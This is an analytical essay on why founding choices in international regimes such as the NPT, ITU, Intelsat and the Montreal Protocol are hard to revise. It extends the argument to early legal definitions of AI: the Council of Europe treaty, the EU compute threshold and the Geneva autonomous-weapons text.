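The baselines also include a share of each country's past HCFC allowance. A later baseline helps a country whose consumption is growing, because the cuts then start from a higher level. Tajikistan had to start cutting HFCs eight years before Qatar had to freeze them.

The subgroups are a kind of exception, since they adapt the old category without deciding who still belongs in it. It is less clear whether this makes the category entrenched. Its original test has lapsed and it fits national incomes poorly, but most parties belong to it and would probably vote for it again. Besides having extra time to comply, members can apply to the fund, hold half the seats on its governing committee, and since 1990 have had their own majority in votes on adjustments. They would lose these benefits by leaving.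 An amendment moving Qatar or China out of the group would bind them only if they ratified it.

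## Artificial intelligence: the first legal definitions

The founders of the Montreal Protocol expected its figures to go out of date and included a quick way to change them. Lawmakers who define artificial intelligence (AI) have only sometimes done the same. The European Commission can revise the number that EU law uses to identify the most powerful models, but any one member of the first AI treaty can block a change to the treaty's definition of AI.

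### The treaty definition and its source

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024. Article 2 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as content, decisions, predictions or recommendations (Council of Europe, 2024). Which software the definition covers depends largely on the word "infers". Software that applies a tax table typed in by an official does not infer on the usual reading, but software that has learned from old tax returns which new ones look suspicious does.

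Nearly all of this wording comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that took part in the drafting, according to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024). The OECD's first definition, from 2019, referred to "human-defined objectives" and listed only predictions, recommendations and decisions as outputs. By 2023 chatbots were writing essays and computer code, which did not fit that list well. That November the OECD's members added "content" and replaced "human-defined" with "explicit or implicit". They could do this easily because the definition is part of a non-binding recommendation. But the US Congress had put much the same 2019 wording into a law in 2020, and the OECD's change did not alter that law.

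The EU's AI Act of 2024 also follows the OECD's definition, and a 2025 legal commentary, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the Act's definition is aligned with the treaty's. Shared wording saves companies and regulators work, and it gives each of these bodies a reason not to change its own version alone.

Changing the treaty's definition would be hard. Under Article 28, an amendment needs approval from the Committee of Ministers, in which only Council of Europe members sit. It then takes effect only when all the parties have accepted it. If 40 states joined, any one of them could block a new definition, whereas only about 34 of the NPT's 191 parties can individually block an amendment. Requiring every party's acceptance does prevent the convention from having two definitions in force at once. The parties' conference may also make recommendations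 on interpretation, which is probably the easier route if the OECD revises its wording again.

The founders also decided who may join. Governments that helped draft the convention, including those of the United States, Canada and Japan, may sign and ratify it. Any other country outside the Council of Europe needs an invitation, which all existing parties must consent to. China, India and Brazil did not take part in the drafting, so a single party could keep any of them out.

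The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. According to the 2025 commentary, eleven member states, the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan, Uruguay and Israel had signed it, but none had ratified it. On 3 June 2025 the European Commission proposed that the EU conclude the treaty (*Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2025). Even in force, the convention would not cover national defence, so its definition would not apply to weapons.

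### The EU's compute threshold

The AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". They must test these models for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A model falls into this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because such capabilities are hard to measure, Article 51 presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication).

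A company whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model is an exception to the presumption. The Commission may also add a model below the threshold to the class.

The Commission can change the figure itself through a *delegated act*, a measure that the EU's legislature has authorised it to adopt alone. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. National parliaments do not have to ratify the change. The Commission has this power for five years from 1 August 2024, and it renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council opposes that.

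An example shows why the figure needs revising. Suppose reaching a certain level of skill took 12 × 10²⁴ operations in 2024, and better training methods cut that number to a third every year. Suppose a medium-sized company's largest training run used 1 × 10²⁴ operations in 2024, and that number quadruples every year. The threshold is 10 in the table's units.

| Year | Operations needed for the 2024 skill level (× 10²⁴) | Presumed risky? | Company's largest run (× 10²⁴) | Presumed risky? |
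|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 12 | Yes | 1 | No |
| 2025 | 4 | No | 4 | No |
| 2026 | 1.3 | No | 16 | Yes |
| 2027 | 0.4 | No | 64 | Yes |

Over time, the fixed number covers fewer models of a given skill and more companies. The table's rates are illustrative but plausible. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), from the institute Epoch AI, estimated that the computation needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, a little slower than the table assumes.

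The right correction depends on the purpose of the threshold. If it is meant to catch a dangerous level of skill that stays fixed, such as the ability to help someone make a pathogen, the number should fall, here from 10²⁵ to about 4 × 10²³ in three years. If it is meant to single out the leading models, and the computation used to train them quadruples every year, the number should rise to about 6 × 10²⁶ over the same period. The Act seems closer to the second aim, because it compares models with the most advanced ones and lets the Commission revise the figure to "reflect the state of the art". Raising the threshold could release a model from the presumption even though it is as dangerous as before.

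Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended such thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) as a first filter, because developers can estimate the computation before training starts and more of it usually produces a more capable model. They did not think the number alone should decide which precautions a company takes. Sara Hooker objected in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between computation and risk is uncertain and changing fast. A developer can also improve a finished model cheaply, for instance by letting it reason longer before it answers. Hooker's point is a good reason not to rely on the figure alone, but it is a weaker objection to a presumption that regulators can override in both directions.

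California's 2025 law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, so a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ would exceed the EU's threshold but not California's.

### "Super Intelligence" and "human control"

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI", but left the legal definition of AI unchanged, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). This is the reverse of reinterpretation, which keeps a word but changes its legal meaning. Researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for systems that surpass human intelligence. An American official could now use the word for a spam filter while a foreign counterpart uses it for a machine that does not yet exist. Any future treaty that restricts superintelligence would therefore need to define the term.

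The United States and China have also agreed on words without defining them. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government's account of the meeting explained what counts as control. A president who approves a launch within two minutes on a computer's recommendation would satisfy a weak definition but not a strong one. American and Soviet negotiators similarly left "control" undefined in the NPT, and governments still argue about what it means.

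### Defining an autonomous weapon in Geneva

The longest dispute over an AI definition concerns lethal autonomous weapons and takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. A group of governmental experts negotiated the wording, and each change altered which weapons the definition covered.

| | Draft debated in 2025 | Draft of December 2025 | Agreed text, September 2026 |
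|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon and other components | "Integrated" | "Functionally integrated" | "Operating together" |
| Tasks | Select and engage a target | Identify, select and engage | Identify, select and engage |
| Deaths | A separate clause | A separate clause | In the main definition |
| Human whose intervention is absent | A "user" | An "operator" | A human "operating the system" |

The wording of the two drafts comes from Reaching Critical Will's disarmament newsletter, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, and from the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025).

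One of the most heated arguments of 2025 was over the word "identify". Requiring a weapon to identify targets, as well as select and engage them, narrows the definition of an autonomous weapon. If a soldier marks ten trucks as hostile and a drone then chooses which of them to destroy, the drone has selected and engaged a target but has arguably not identified one. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the chair put the word back into the draft for 2026. The December draft also had a clause to limit the narrowing, under which a weapon could still count as autonomous even if a human had set the parameters of its targets.

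The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement the next day, according to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

Before the experts adopted the text, the chair put several understandings on record, which appear in an automatic United Nations transcript. One was that a system is judged by what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The group had considered proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function and had not adopted them. The chair also distinguished a "specific group of targets", which the attackers have determined, from a class of targets from which the weapon selects.

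If a commander sees five tanks on a road and fires missiles that divide the targets among themselves, the missiles fall outside the definition because the tanks are a specific group. A drone that searches a valley for any tank of a certain model falls inside it, even though the commander chose both the model and the valley. Some delegations had worried that excluding "fire-and-forget" weapons could make the definition too narrow, according to another United Nations transcript.

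Aurel Sari, a specialist in the law of war, thinks the text leaves key questions open. His *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) describes a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so under the old wording the station was not "functionally integrated" with it, but under the new wording the two may well be "operating together". In a modern network, one sensor may detect a target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it and whichever launcher is free may fire, so the parts that make up the weapon can change from one attack to the next. Sari adds that governments might then have to legally review equipment that is not itself a weapon. The chair said the new phrase meant the same as the old one and was chosen only to avoid terms that delegations understood differently.

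The definition may also not cover the use of AI that has caused most concern in recent wars. SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute, pointed out that an earlier draft left out software that recommends targets to human officers, which Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. The September text seems to have the same gap, since an officer who approves each strike is intervening, even if only briefly.

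The definition is provisional and so far binds no one. The chair called it a "working characterization", and Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that it was descriptive and without prejudice to later understandings. Still, the NPT's definition of a nuclear-weapon State did not change after the two superpowers agreed on a draft. In Geneva any of 128 governments can refuse new wording, so the September text is the likely starting point for whatever follows.

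### The November 2026 review conference

The parties met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding protocol, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. Russia and the United States opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing laws of war were enough.

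On 21 November the conference gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument. The parties will decide whether it will be legally binding only after it is drafted. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate for a treaty. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiators to begin drafting one in 2026.

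The same governments had accepted the definition eleven weeks earlier, so it was not the main obstacle. They may have accepted it more easily because nobody yet knew which duties would depend on it. Once a ban applies to everything the definition covers, the phrases "operating together" and "specific group of targets" will matter far more, and governments will have reason to reopen them.

### The nuclear analogy

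Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 English-language papers and reports that draw on a nuclear case or theory and make recommendations for AI. She found them by searching academic databases and the web, and grouped them under four topics: the early development of a technology, security strategy, international institutions and domestic safety rules.

The works on early development focus on the years around 1945. Zaidi and Dafoe, whom Hatz cites, found that between 1944 and 1951 governments seriously considered ideas that would normally have seemed naive. One was the American Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They expect rivals to reject, for the same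 reason, AI proposals that lock in one country's lead.

Other works propose a club of advanced states that would control the supply of AI chips, as nuclear exporters control reactors and fuel. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" would combine domestic safety rules, shared benefits, and restrictions on countries that stay out. Hatz notes that such clubs risk dividing the world into privileged and excluded states, as critics say the NPT does. Even without a cut-off date like the NPT's, a rule that only countries with a licensing system may buy chips would create two classes of states, although a country could move from one to the other.

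Critics reply that AI is too different from nuclear weapons for the analogy to help. Nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Private companies do much of the AI research, software is hard to detect, experts disagree about the risks and the technology changes quickly. Hatz answers that a comparison can be useful without close similarity, because it supplies concepts, widens the range of policies people will consider and can show why a nuclear solution would fail for AI.

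Her answer is convincing for historians' questions but less so for institutional design. If both a match and a mismatch count as a lesson, the analogy can hardly fail, so it gives a government little help in deciding whether to copy a particular rule. Her selection criteria also favour the analogy, because she included only works that draw recommendations from nuclear history.

The NPT's drafters could use a test explosion as the criterion in their definition, but AI has no comparable event. A training run is the nearest equivalent, but regulators depend largely on the developer to report its size, and the same number of operations produces a better model each year.

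### Settling terms early or waiting

David Collingridge described the underlying dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but its effects are hard to foresee. By the time the effects are clear, changing the technology has become slow and expensive.

The argument for settling terms early is that few people yet have anything to lose, as with satellite broadcasting in 1977. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that advocates of a treaty on autonomous weapons similarly want rules before the weapons become too common to regulate easily. It quotes Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, complaining that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". Secrecy is unlikely to provide more time either. Ord, another author in Hatz's review, points out that Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, the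 wartime atomic bomb programme. He expects rival AI developers to stay close behind the leader, which would leave little time for safety work put off until the last moment.

Those who favor waiting can point to the OECD, whose members had to rewrite their definition after four years, and to the satellite power limits that engineers based on constellations nobody had built. They can also argue that the main powers are not ready. Boudreaux and colleagues think the NPT became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and shared an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They expect no comparable agreement on AI until the major powers agree on what stability would mean.

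This last argument is about when governments will accept binding duties, and it gives them little reason to put off agreeing on terms. The parties in Geneva agreed on a definition while they still disagreed on whether to have a treaty. The risk of error is greater for numbers, which lose their meaning as methods improve, than for a broad phrase such as "infers from the input". But delay can also reduce the options, because companies and armies keep building while diplomats talk. By 2028, when the experts' new mandate ends, more armies may own weapons that fall just inside or just outside the September wording, and each will know whether it wants the definition to cover them.

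## Which features made founding choices hard to revise

The older founding choices have a much longer record than the legal definitions of AI. The table compares these older choices with two of the AI rules.

| Founding choice | Who set it | Kind | Formal rule for change | Who gains most | Outside option | Route used so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-come priority for frequencies and orbits | Radio powers, 1927 and 1947; ITU conferences, 1963 and 1971 | Category | ITU conference, one vote per state | Early users | Transmit without protection | Exception |
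| Radio service categories | Conferences of 1927 and 1947 | Category | ITU conference | Existing users and regulators | Own rules at home | Exception, by footnote |
| Distress frequency, 500 kHz | Conferences from 1906 to 1927 | Number | ITU conference or maritime treaty | All shipping | None of value | Amendment of the maritime treaty |
| Satellite power limits | ITU conference, 2000 | Number | ITU conference | Geostationary operators | Exempt one's own territory | Exception |
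| NPT cut-off date | United States and Soviet Union, 1967 | Number that creates a category | Majority, with about 34 vetoes | Five nuclear-weapon States | Stay out or leave | Exception |
| Ban on "national appropriation" in space | Mainly the same two powers, 1966 | Undefined term | Majority, binding only those that accept | States able to mine first | National mining law | Reinterpretation |
| "Launching State" | COPUOS members, 1972 | Category | Majority, binding only those that accept | Victims of damage | Contracts on repayment | Side agreements |
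| American control of the root zone | United States, 1998 | Category with one member | None | United States | Filtering at home, rival root | Withdrawal by the holder |
| Intelsat voting shares | United States and 18 others, 1964 | Number | Compulsory renegotiation | United States | Cables, future regional satellites | New agreement |
| Ozone limits | Montreal Protocol parties, 1987 | Number | Two-thirds vote that binds everyone | Everyone, and makers of substitutes | Stay out or leave | Adjustment |
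| Montreal's developing-country group | Montreal Protocol parties, 1987 | Category | Amendment, binding only those that ratify | Most members | Stay out or leave | Exception |
| AI treaty definition | Council of Europe and partners, 2024 | Term | Acceptance by every party | No clear group | Not joining | None yet |
| EU compute threshold | EU legislature, 2024 | Number | Commission act, unless Parliament or Council objects | Developers just below it | Leave the EU market | None yet |

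Members used exceptions more often than any other route. They never changed a rule in these cases over the final objection of the government that gained most from it, and even Intelsat's members needed an American signature.

### Vetoes and end dates

A veto held by the beneficiaries of a founding choice fits only some cases. It fits the privilege of the five nuclear-weapon States, since each of them can block an amendment that would remove it. But the parties to the Outer Space Treaty have never amended its text, even though no state has a veto. Comsat could block any major decision in Intelsat by itself, yet it lost its majority because it could not make foreign telephone companies send their calls by satellite. The number of vetoes is also a poor guide, since all 45 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group had one when they exempted India.

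Those who benefit from existing rules can also preserve them without a veto. *Political Spectrum without Borders*, a paper that applies the economics of politics to the ITU, attributes some of the agency's problems to bureaucratic inertia and to rent-seeking, meaning efforts by companies and governments to gain from the rules themselves. In 2023, a review of the satellite power limits never reached the agenda, which is consistent with that explanation.

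Permanent duration only partly explains why founding choices were hard to revise. The power limits have no end date, so the operators they protect can keep them by blocking any decision to change them. But the ozone limits have no end date either, and the parties tightened them within three years. A deadline makes revision easier only for the questions it requires members to decide. The NPT had one, but the 1995 decision to extend the treaty did not change the cut-off. Intelsat's interim clause had a much larger effect because it opened the whole arrangement, including the votes, to renegotiation.

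### Equipment and common standards

The orbital plans fit the idea that a rule is harder to revise once people have invested in equipment built to it. In 1977 governments shared out positions for broadcasting satellites that hardly anyone had built, but in 1988 they left the busiest commercial bands out of the plan. CFCs are the counterexample, because developed countries gave up nearly all uses within nine years even though industry had invested in them for decades. CFC producers could hope to sell the replacements, unlike the strawberry growers who relied on methyl bromide. So the amount invested seems to matter less than whether the same people will earn money under the new rule.

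The value of a common standard explains why nobody has replaced the root zone, but not why ships gave up the 500 kHz distress frequency. Few rules depended more on everyone using the same standard. A common standard makes it hard for one user to switch alone, but it adds much less difficulty when everyone switches together, if some institution can set a date and keep the old system running until then.

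### Outside options can work both ways

Control of the internet's DNS root fits the idea that rules last when members lack alternatives. Governments that disliked American control had no better option, and it stayed in place from 2003 until the United States decided to change it. The idea does not explain why the NPT's definition of a nuclear-weapon state stayed the same, since India had an excellent alternative in staying outside the treaty and keeping its weapons.

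An alternative gives a dissatisfied member leverage, but it can also leave that member with less reason to press for change. Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes this second effect in Nigeria's railways, which performed badly despite competition from lorries, partly because the customers most likely to complain had moved their goods to the roads. Similarly, American exemptions from the satellite power limits have satisfied two of the companies that had pressed hardest for new limits.

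The same choice arises in mobile telephony. Writing about the 2019 radio conference, the telecoms scholar Rob Frieden noted that carriers in many countries had begun selling fifth-generation services before governments finished allocating frequencies for them. These carriers gained time but risked building on frequencies that other countries might not adopt. The effect of such a head start depends on how much the early movers need foreign networks to match their own. It may push the conference towards their choice of frequencies, or merely let them ignore the conference's decision.

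### Status, copies and two-power deals

Categories that confer status tend to last. Lipscy's example is the United Nations Security Council, whose five permanent members are still the main Allied powers of the Second World War. Japan and Germany have no permanent seats, although together they paid about 20% of the UN's regular budget in 2010, compared with 3.2% for China and 1.6% for Russia, which are both permanent members. The exception in the table is the root zone, where the United States gave up a status that had become a liability.

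Copying a definition into other rules can preserve it or make it easier to work around. An American statute still uses the OECD's 2019 wording on AI, although the OECD has replaced it. But because the Nuclear Suppliers Group had copied the NPT's categories, governments could make an exception for India in the group's rules instead of in the treaty.

The last feature that may make a founding choice hard to revise is that it began as a deal between two powers. The NPT date fits, since it came out of private American and Soviet talks, but first-come priority has lasted longer without such a deal. A two-power deal also does not settle what a vague text means, since the United States passed its space mining law in 2015 without asking Russia. Washington and Moscow largely agreed only two of the rules in the table between themselves. Both date from 1966 and 1967, so the effect of their origin cannot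 be separated from the effect of the period.

No candidate passes every test, which is why political scientists have looked for deeper explanations.

### Rising costs of switching

Pierson argues that politics is especially prone to increasing returns. He begins with the example of an urn that holds one black and one red ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The first draw raises the drawn colour's share from 50% to 67%. If the urn already holds fifty balls of each colour, one more draw raises it only from 50% to 50.5%. The mixture eventually settles at an unpredictable proportion, which early draws influence far more than late ones.

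Arthur had identified four conditions that produce this pattern in technology, and Pierson applies them to political institutions:

- **Set-up costs.** Writing a world table of frequencies is expensive, so governments prefer to go on using the one they have.
- **Learning.** Regulators and engineers become skilled in the existing system.
- **Coordination.** The rule is worth more to each user when others follow it.
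- **Expectations.** People back the option that they think others will back. A government that expects every proposal to move the NPT date to fail will not make one.

Pierson adds several features that make reversal harder in politics than in markets. Competitors rarely drive out a bad institution. Those who win authority can use it to change the rules in their own favour. Politicians also look only a few years ahead, while the burdens of switching come before the benefits. He quotes David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, who in 1981 declined to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010.

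Much of his evidence is about how long things last. For example, Theda Skocpol studied 58 American voluntary associations, each of which had at some point enrolled more than 1% of the population (half that for single-sex groups). At the end of the 1990s, 26 were still above that line, including ten of the 40 founded before 1900. This shows that organisations can be durable, but more than half had dropped below the line, and the study does not show why the others stayed above it. Steady demand for what they offered would produce the same figures.

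Pierson also allows for an exception that closely fits the distress frequency. A government can use its authority to move everyone to a new path at once, as Britain did when it adopted metric measures. He expects this to work mainly where switching is cheap and the difficulty is getting people to move at the same time. Replacing radio equipment on the world's ships was not cheap, so the 500 kHz case suggests that the exception is somewhat wider than he thought.

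### Power over which rule to choose

In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), the political scientist Stephen Krasner argued that disputes over global communications were about who would gain more from cooperation. Many scholars had instead treated international rules as a cure for market failure, where everyone would be better off if they cooperated. A simple game shows the difference. Two countries choose between frequency plans A and B, and their radios work together only if both choose the same plan. In each cell, the first number is country 1's gain and the second is country 2's.

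| | Country 2 chooses A | Country 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 chooses A** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Country 1 chooses B** | 0, 0 | 2, 4 |

Both countries prefer any agreement to none, but moving from A to B always makes country 1 worse off. Power can settle which plan they use, but better information or a neutral secretariat cannot. If country 1 builds its network first, country 2 will also adopt plan A, because a payoff of 2 is better than 0. If country 2 then grows until a purely domestic network on plan B is worth 3 to it, it will no longer accept plan A, and country 1 will have to move to B or offer something in return for keeping A.

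Krasner's main finding is that no regime formed where powerful states could act alone, as in broadcasting across borders and photographing other countries from satellites. States did create regimes where even the powerful ones needed others to coordinate, as with radio frequencies and telecommunications, and the rules changed as national power shifted.

The orbital plans of the 1980s support Krasner's account quite well. Developing countries had the votes but no satellites, and they won little in the bands that incumbents were using. The satellite power limits are harder to explain this way, because the United States is the strongest country in satellite communication and its proposal to review them still failed in 2023. The United States later got what it wanted on its own territory, which Krasner's supporters could fairly cite as evidence of American power, but the treaty's limits have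 not changed.

### Competition between institutions

In Krasner's game, country 2 gains influence when it has an alternative, and Lipscy asks why some policy areas offer alternatives and others do not. Many kinds of donor can give development aid, so a member that dislikes the World Bank can lend the money itself or through another body. Rescuing countries from a financial crisis, however, takes large sums at short notice, a view of the whole world's finances and political cover for unpopular conditions, all of which favour a single institution, the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Lipscy therefore expects the World Bank to adapt to shifts in power faster than the IMF does.

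Comparing the IMF and the World Bank is a good test because both date from the Bretton Woods conference of 1944. Lipscy notes in *Explaining Institutional Change* (2015) that they have identical membership and internal rules, so these cannot explain any difference between them. His statistical tests found that bargaining outcomes in the two had diverged sharply, in the direction the theory implies. When Japan campaigned for more influence in the 1980s, for example, it achieved its aims much more quickly in the World Bank than in the IMF.

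The World Bank has adapted faster than the IMF, but still slowly. Vestergaard and Wade (2025), in *How Western states keep the lead in the World Bank*, describe attempts since 2008 to bring votes into line with economic weight, and find the Bank still "strikingly misaligned", with China, India and Indonesia markedly underrepresented. China had the kind of alternative that Lipscy's theory calls for, since it is a large lender in its own right and led the founding of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. This suggests that alternatives affect the speed of change more reliably than how far it goes.

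Lipscy's theory also focuses narrowly on members' influence and representation. It applies directly to Intelsat's votes and control of the root zone, but less to a figure such as an ozone limit, which governments may want to change for scientific reasons even if nobody's influence has shifted.

### Flexibility that founders choose

Pierson, Krasner and Lipscy explain what happens to rules after governments make them, while the political scientist Barbara Koremenos studies how governments plan for change when they write them. In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos (2016) studied a random sample of treaties on economics, the environment, human rights and security, and found that the typical agreement has a finite duration. More than 80% of the economic agreements had an end date, as did just over half of the environmental ones. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, a chapter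 of the same book, reports that about 70% of the sampled treaties let members withdraw, but only 19% had an escape clause, which lets a member suspend its obligations temporarily without leaving.

Governments might want a treaty to have an end date because its benefits can shift unpredictably. For example, two countries might each gain 5 a year from a treaty until circumstances change after five years, when one starts to gain 9 a year and the other 1. Neither knows in advance which it will be. They could sign a permanent treaty, or one that expires after ten years, when they would renegotiate, each losing 3 in the process but restoring the equal split.

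| Total gains over 20 years | Lucky country | Unlucky country | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent treaty | 160 | 40 | 100 |
| Ten-year treaty, then a new one | 117 | 77 | 97 |

The shorter treaty leaves each country 3 worse off on average but protects it against ending up with 40. *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, an earlier paper by Koremenos, derives the general result. Governments choose finite duration more often when the future is more uncertain and they are more risk-averse, and less often when renegotiation is expensive. These predictions held up in a random sample of agreements.

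Intelsat matches this reasoning almost exactly. In 1964 nobody knew how satellites would develop, and the founders provided for a renegotiation. The power limits of 2000 do not match it, because they rested on just as much guesswork but have no expiry date. An expiry date may have seemed unnecessary because ITU's members meet every few years, but a regular meeting does not guarantee that a given subject reaches the agenda. The AI treaty also fits poorly, because its founders faced very uncertain technology but chose a rule that lets any party block an amendment, relying on a broad definition to absorb the changes. Koremenos's findings describe tendencies across many treaties, so one or two exceptions cannot refute them.

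### Cases that separate the theories

Several famous cases cannot help in choosing between these explanations because the expected outcome is the same under all of them. The table lists four cases where the expected outcomes differ and gives the outcome expected under each explanation.

| Case | Rising costs (Pierson) | Power (Krasner) | Alternatives (Lipscy) | Design (Koremenos) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
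| Distress frequency, 1988 | Stays | Unclear | Stays | Can change | Replaced by 1999 |
| Intelsat votes, 1969–71 | Can still change | Little change | Changes | Changes | Changed |
| Root zone, 2000–2013 | Stays | Stays | Stays | Ends as planned | Stayed |
| Power limits, 2023 | Stay | Change | Change | Stay | Stayed |

The distress frequency case tests the effect of treaty design because the maritime treaty had a quick procedure for technical changes. In the Intelsat case, the balance of power in 1969 favoured the United States, though Krasner's argument could still hold if other countries' growing share of telephone traffic counts as power. American control of the internet's root was supposed to end in 2000, but that end date provided little flexibility because the Commerce Department could extend its own contract.

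The entry on alternatives for the power limits is the least certain. The United States could already exempt its own territory in 2023, but had not yet done so, and other governments may have doubted that it would. The conference expected in about 2031 will be a better test. If alternatives mainly give countries leverage to change the limits, the American exemption and any that follow it should push the members to agree on new figures, but if they mainly let countries avoid the limits, the old figures will probably survive while more countries opt out.

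All four arguments also concern whether a rule's text changes, but its effects can change while the text stays the same. Farrell and Newman borrow two terms for this from research on domestic politics. *Drift* happens when a rule stays the same while the world around it changes, as when a welfare payment that does not rise with prices buys less each year. *Conversion* happens when people turn a rule to a purpose its drafters did not intend. The scholars who developed these ideas expect both where many actors can veto a formal revision. The power limits have drifted, since they now restrict thousands of working satellites. The Russian organisation that had .su added to ISO's reserved list converted a standards body's exception into a way around ICANN's rule. Farrell and Newman also argue more broadly that institutions can wear away their own support, which is hard to explain through increasing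 returns.

### How far a few famous cases can go

Thirteen cases are too few to show how much each of eight possible causes matters. If each cause is either present or absent, there are 256 combinations, and the table covers at most thirteen. The cases are also not independent, because the United States took part in founding nearly all of the regimes, four belong to the ITU, and the NPT and the Outer Space Treaty came from the same two governments in the same years. Adding more cases from this small group of technology treaties would therefore help less than adding the same number of independent cases.

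Studying only famously rigid rules can badly mislead. Suppose 80 of 100 regimes give some member a veto, and ten of those 80 become entrenched, as do two of the 20 without a veto. Someone who studied only the twelve entrenched regimes would find vetoes in ten of them, or 83%, and might conclude that the veto was the main cause. But the rate of entrenchment is 12.5% with a veto and 10% without, a difference that could easily be chance. Measuring such rates requires a random sample such as Koremenos's. Her sample also suggests that the famous cases may be unusual, since the typical treaty expires and many of the best-known founding rules belong to treaties that never do.

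It is also hard to tell whether people leave a rule unchallenged because they are resigned to it or because they are content with it. Pierson revives an old argument from the study of local politics that where power is most unequal, its holders seldom need to use it openly, because others expect to lose and do not raise the issue. On this view, a rule that nobody challenges might be the most entrenched of all. It might equally be the most popular, which makes the idea hard to test.

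Members may leave a founding choice in place because they are content with it or because the barrier to revising it is too high. Decisions to which that barrier does not apply help distinguish the two, as they did for the NPT's cut-off date. So do objections that members go to some trouble to make. Colombia's decades of declarations about the geostationary orbit, for example, are hard to interpret as contentment.

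### The case for rigid rules

A rule that is hard to change can be useful because it makes promises believable. Pierson describes the standard example from economic history, a monarch who wants subjects to invest but could later seize what they earn. If the monarch gives parliament control over taxes, the subjects invest more and the country grows faster, so the monarch may gain from having less freedom. Politicians also bind their successors. Pierson quotes the political scientist Terry Moe, who writes that designers who fear their opponents "purposely create structures that even they cannot control".

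Farrell and Newman describe a version of this argument applied to world politics. In the 1990s, John Ikenberry and his colleagues attributed the stability of the Western order after 1945 partly to institutions that were hard to undo, which made weaker states less afraid that the strong would use their power against them. On this view, entrenchment helps persuade weaker states to join.

The argument is strongest for the NPT's membership rule, because a country that gives up the option of building a bomb needs to believe that the parties will not later admit a rival that kept that option.

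Protecting investors requires less rigidity than is often claimed. Suppose a satellite costs $500 million to build and run and earns $40 million a year for 15 years, for a profit of $100 million. If a rule change after five years halves its income, it loses $100 million instead. Leaving interest aside, a company that thinks the chance of such a change is above one half will not build it. But if the new rule applies only to satellites launched later, the rule can change and the company still makes its full profit. Investors need protection for their equipment, which a transition period can supply. Intelsat's founders took this approach in 1964 when they required any new terms to safeguard existing investments. The American satellite rules of 2026 have no transition period, so geostationary operators have better grounds to complain about the timing than about the change itself.

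Koremenos's data also suggest that trust does not require permanence. Economic agreements are the treaties that most often expire, even though private money depends on governments keeping their word in them. She has argued that under common conditions a finite term is what makes a promise credible, because a government is more likely to keep a commitment that ends before circumstances make it unbearable.

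Making a treaty hard to amend also helps only the parties whose benefits the text states precisely. The NPT's amendment rule protects the ban on making nuclear weapons and the duty to negotiate on disarmament equally, but only the ban is definite enough to be a firm promise. The states without nuclear weapons made most of the firm promises.
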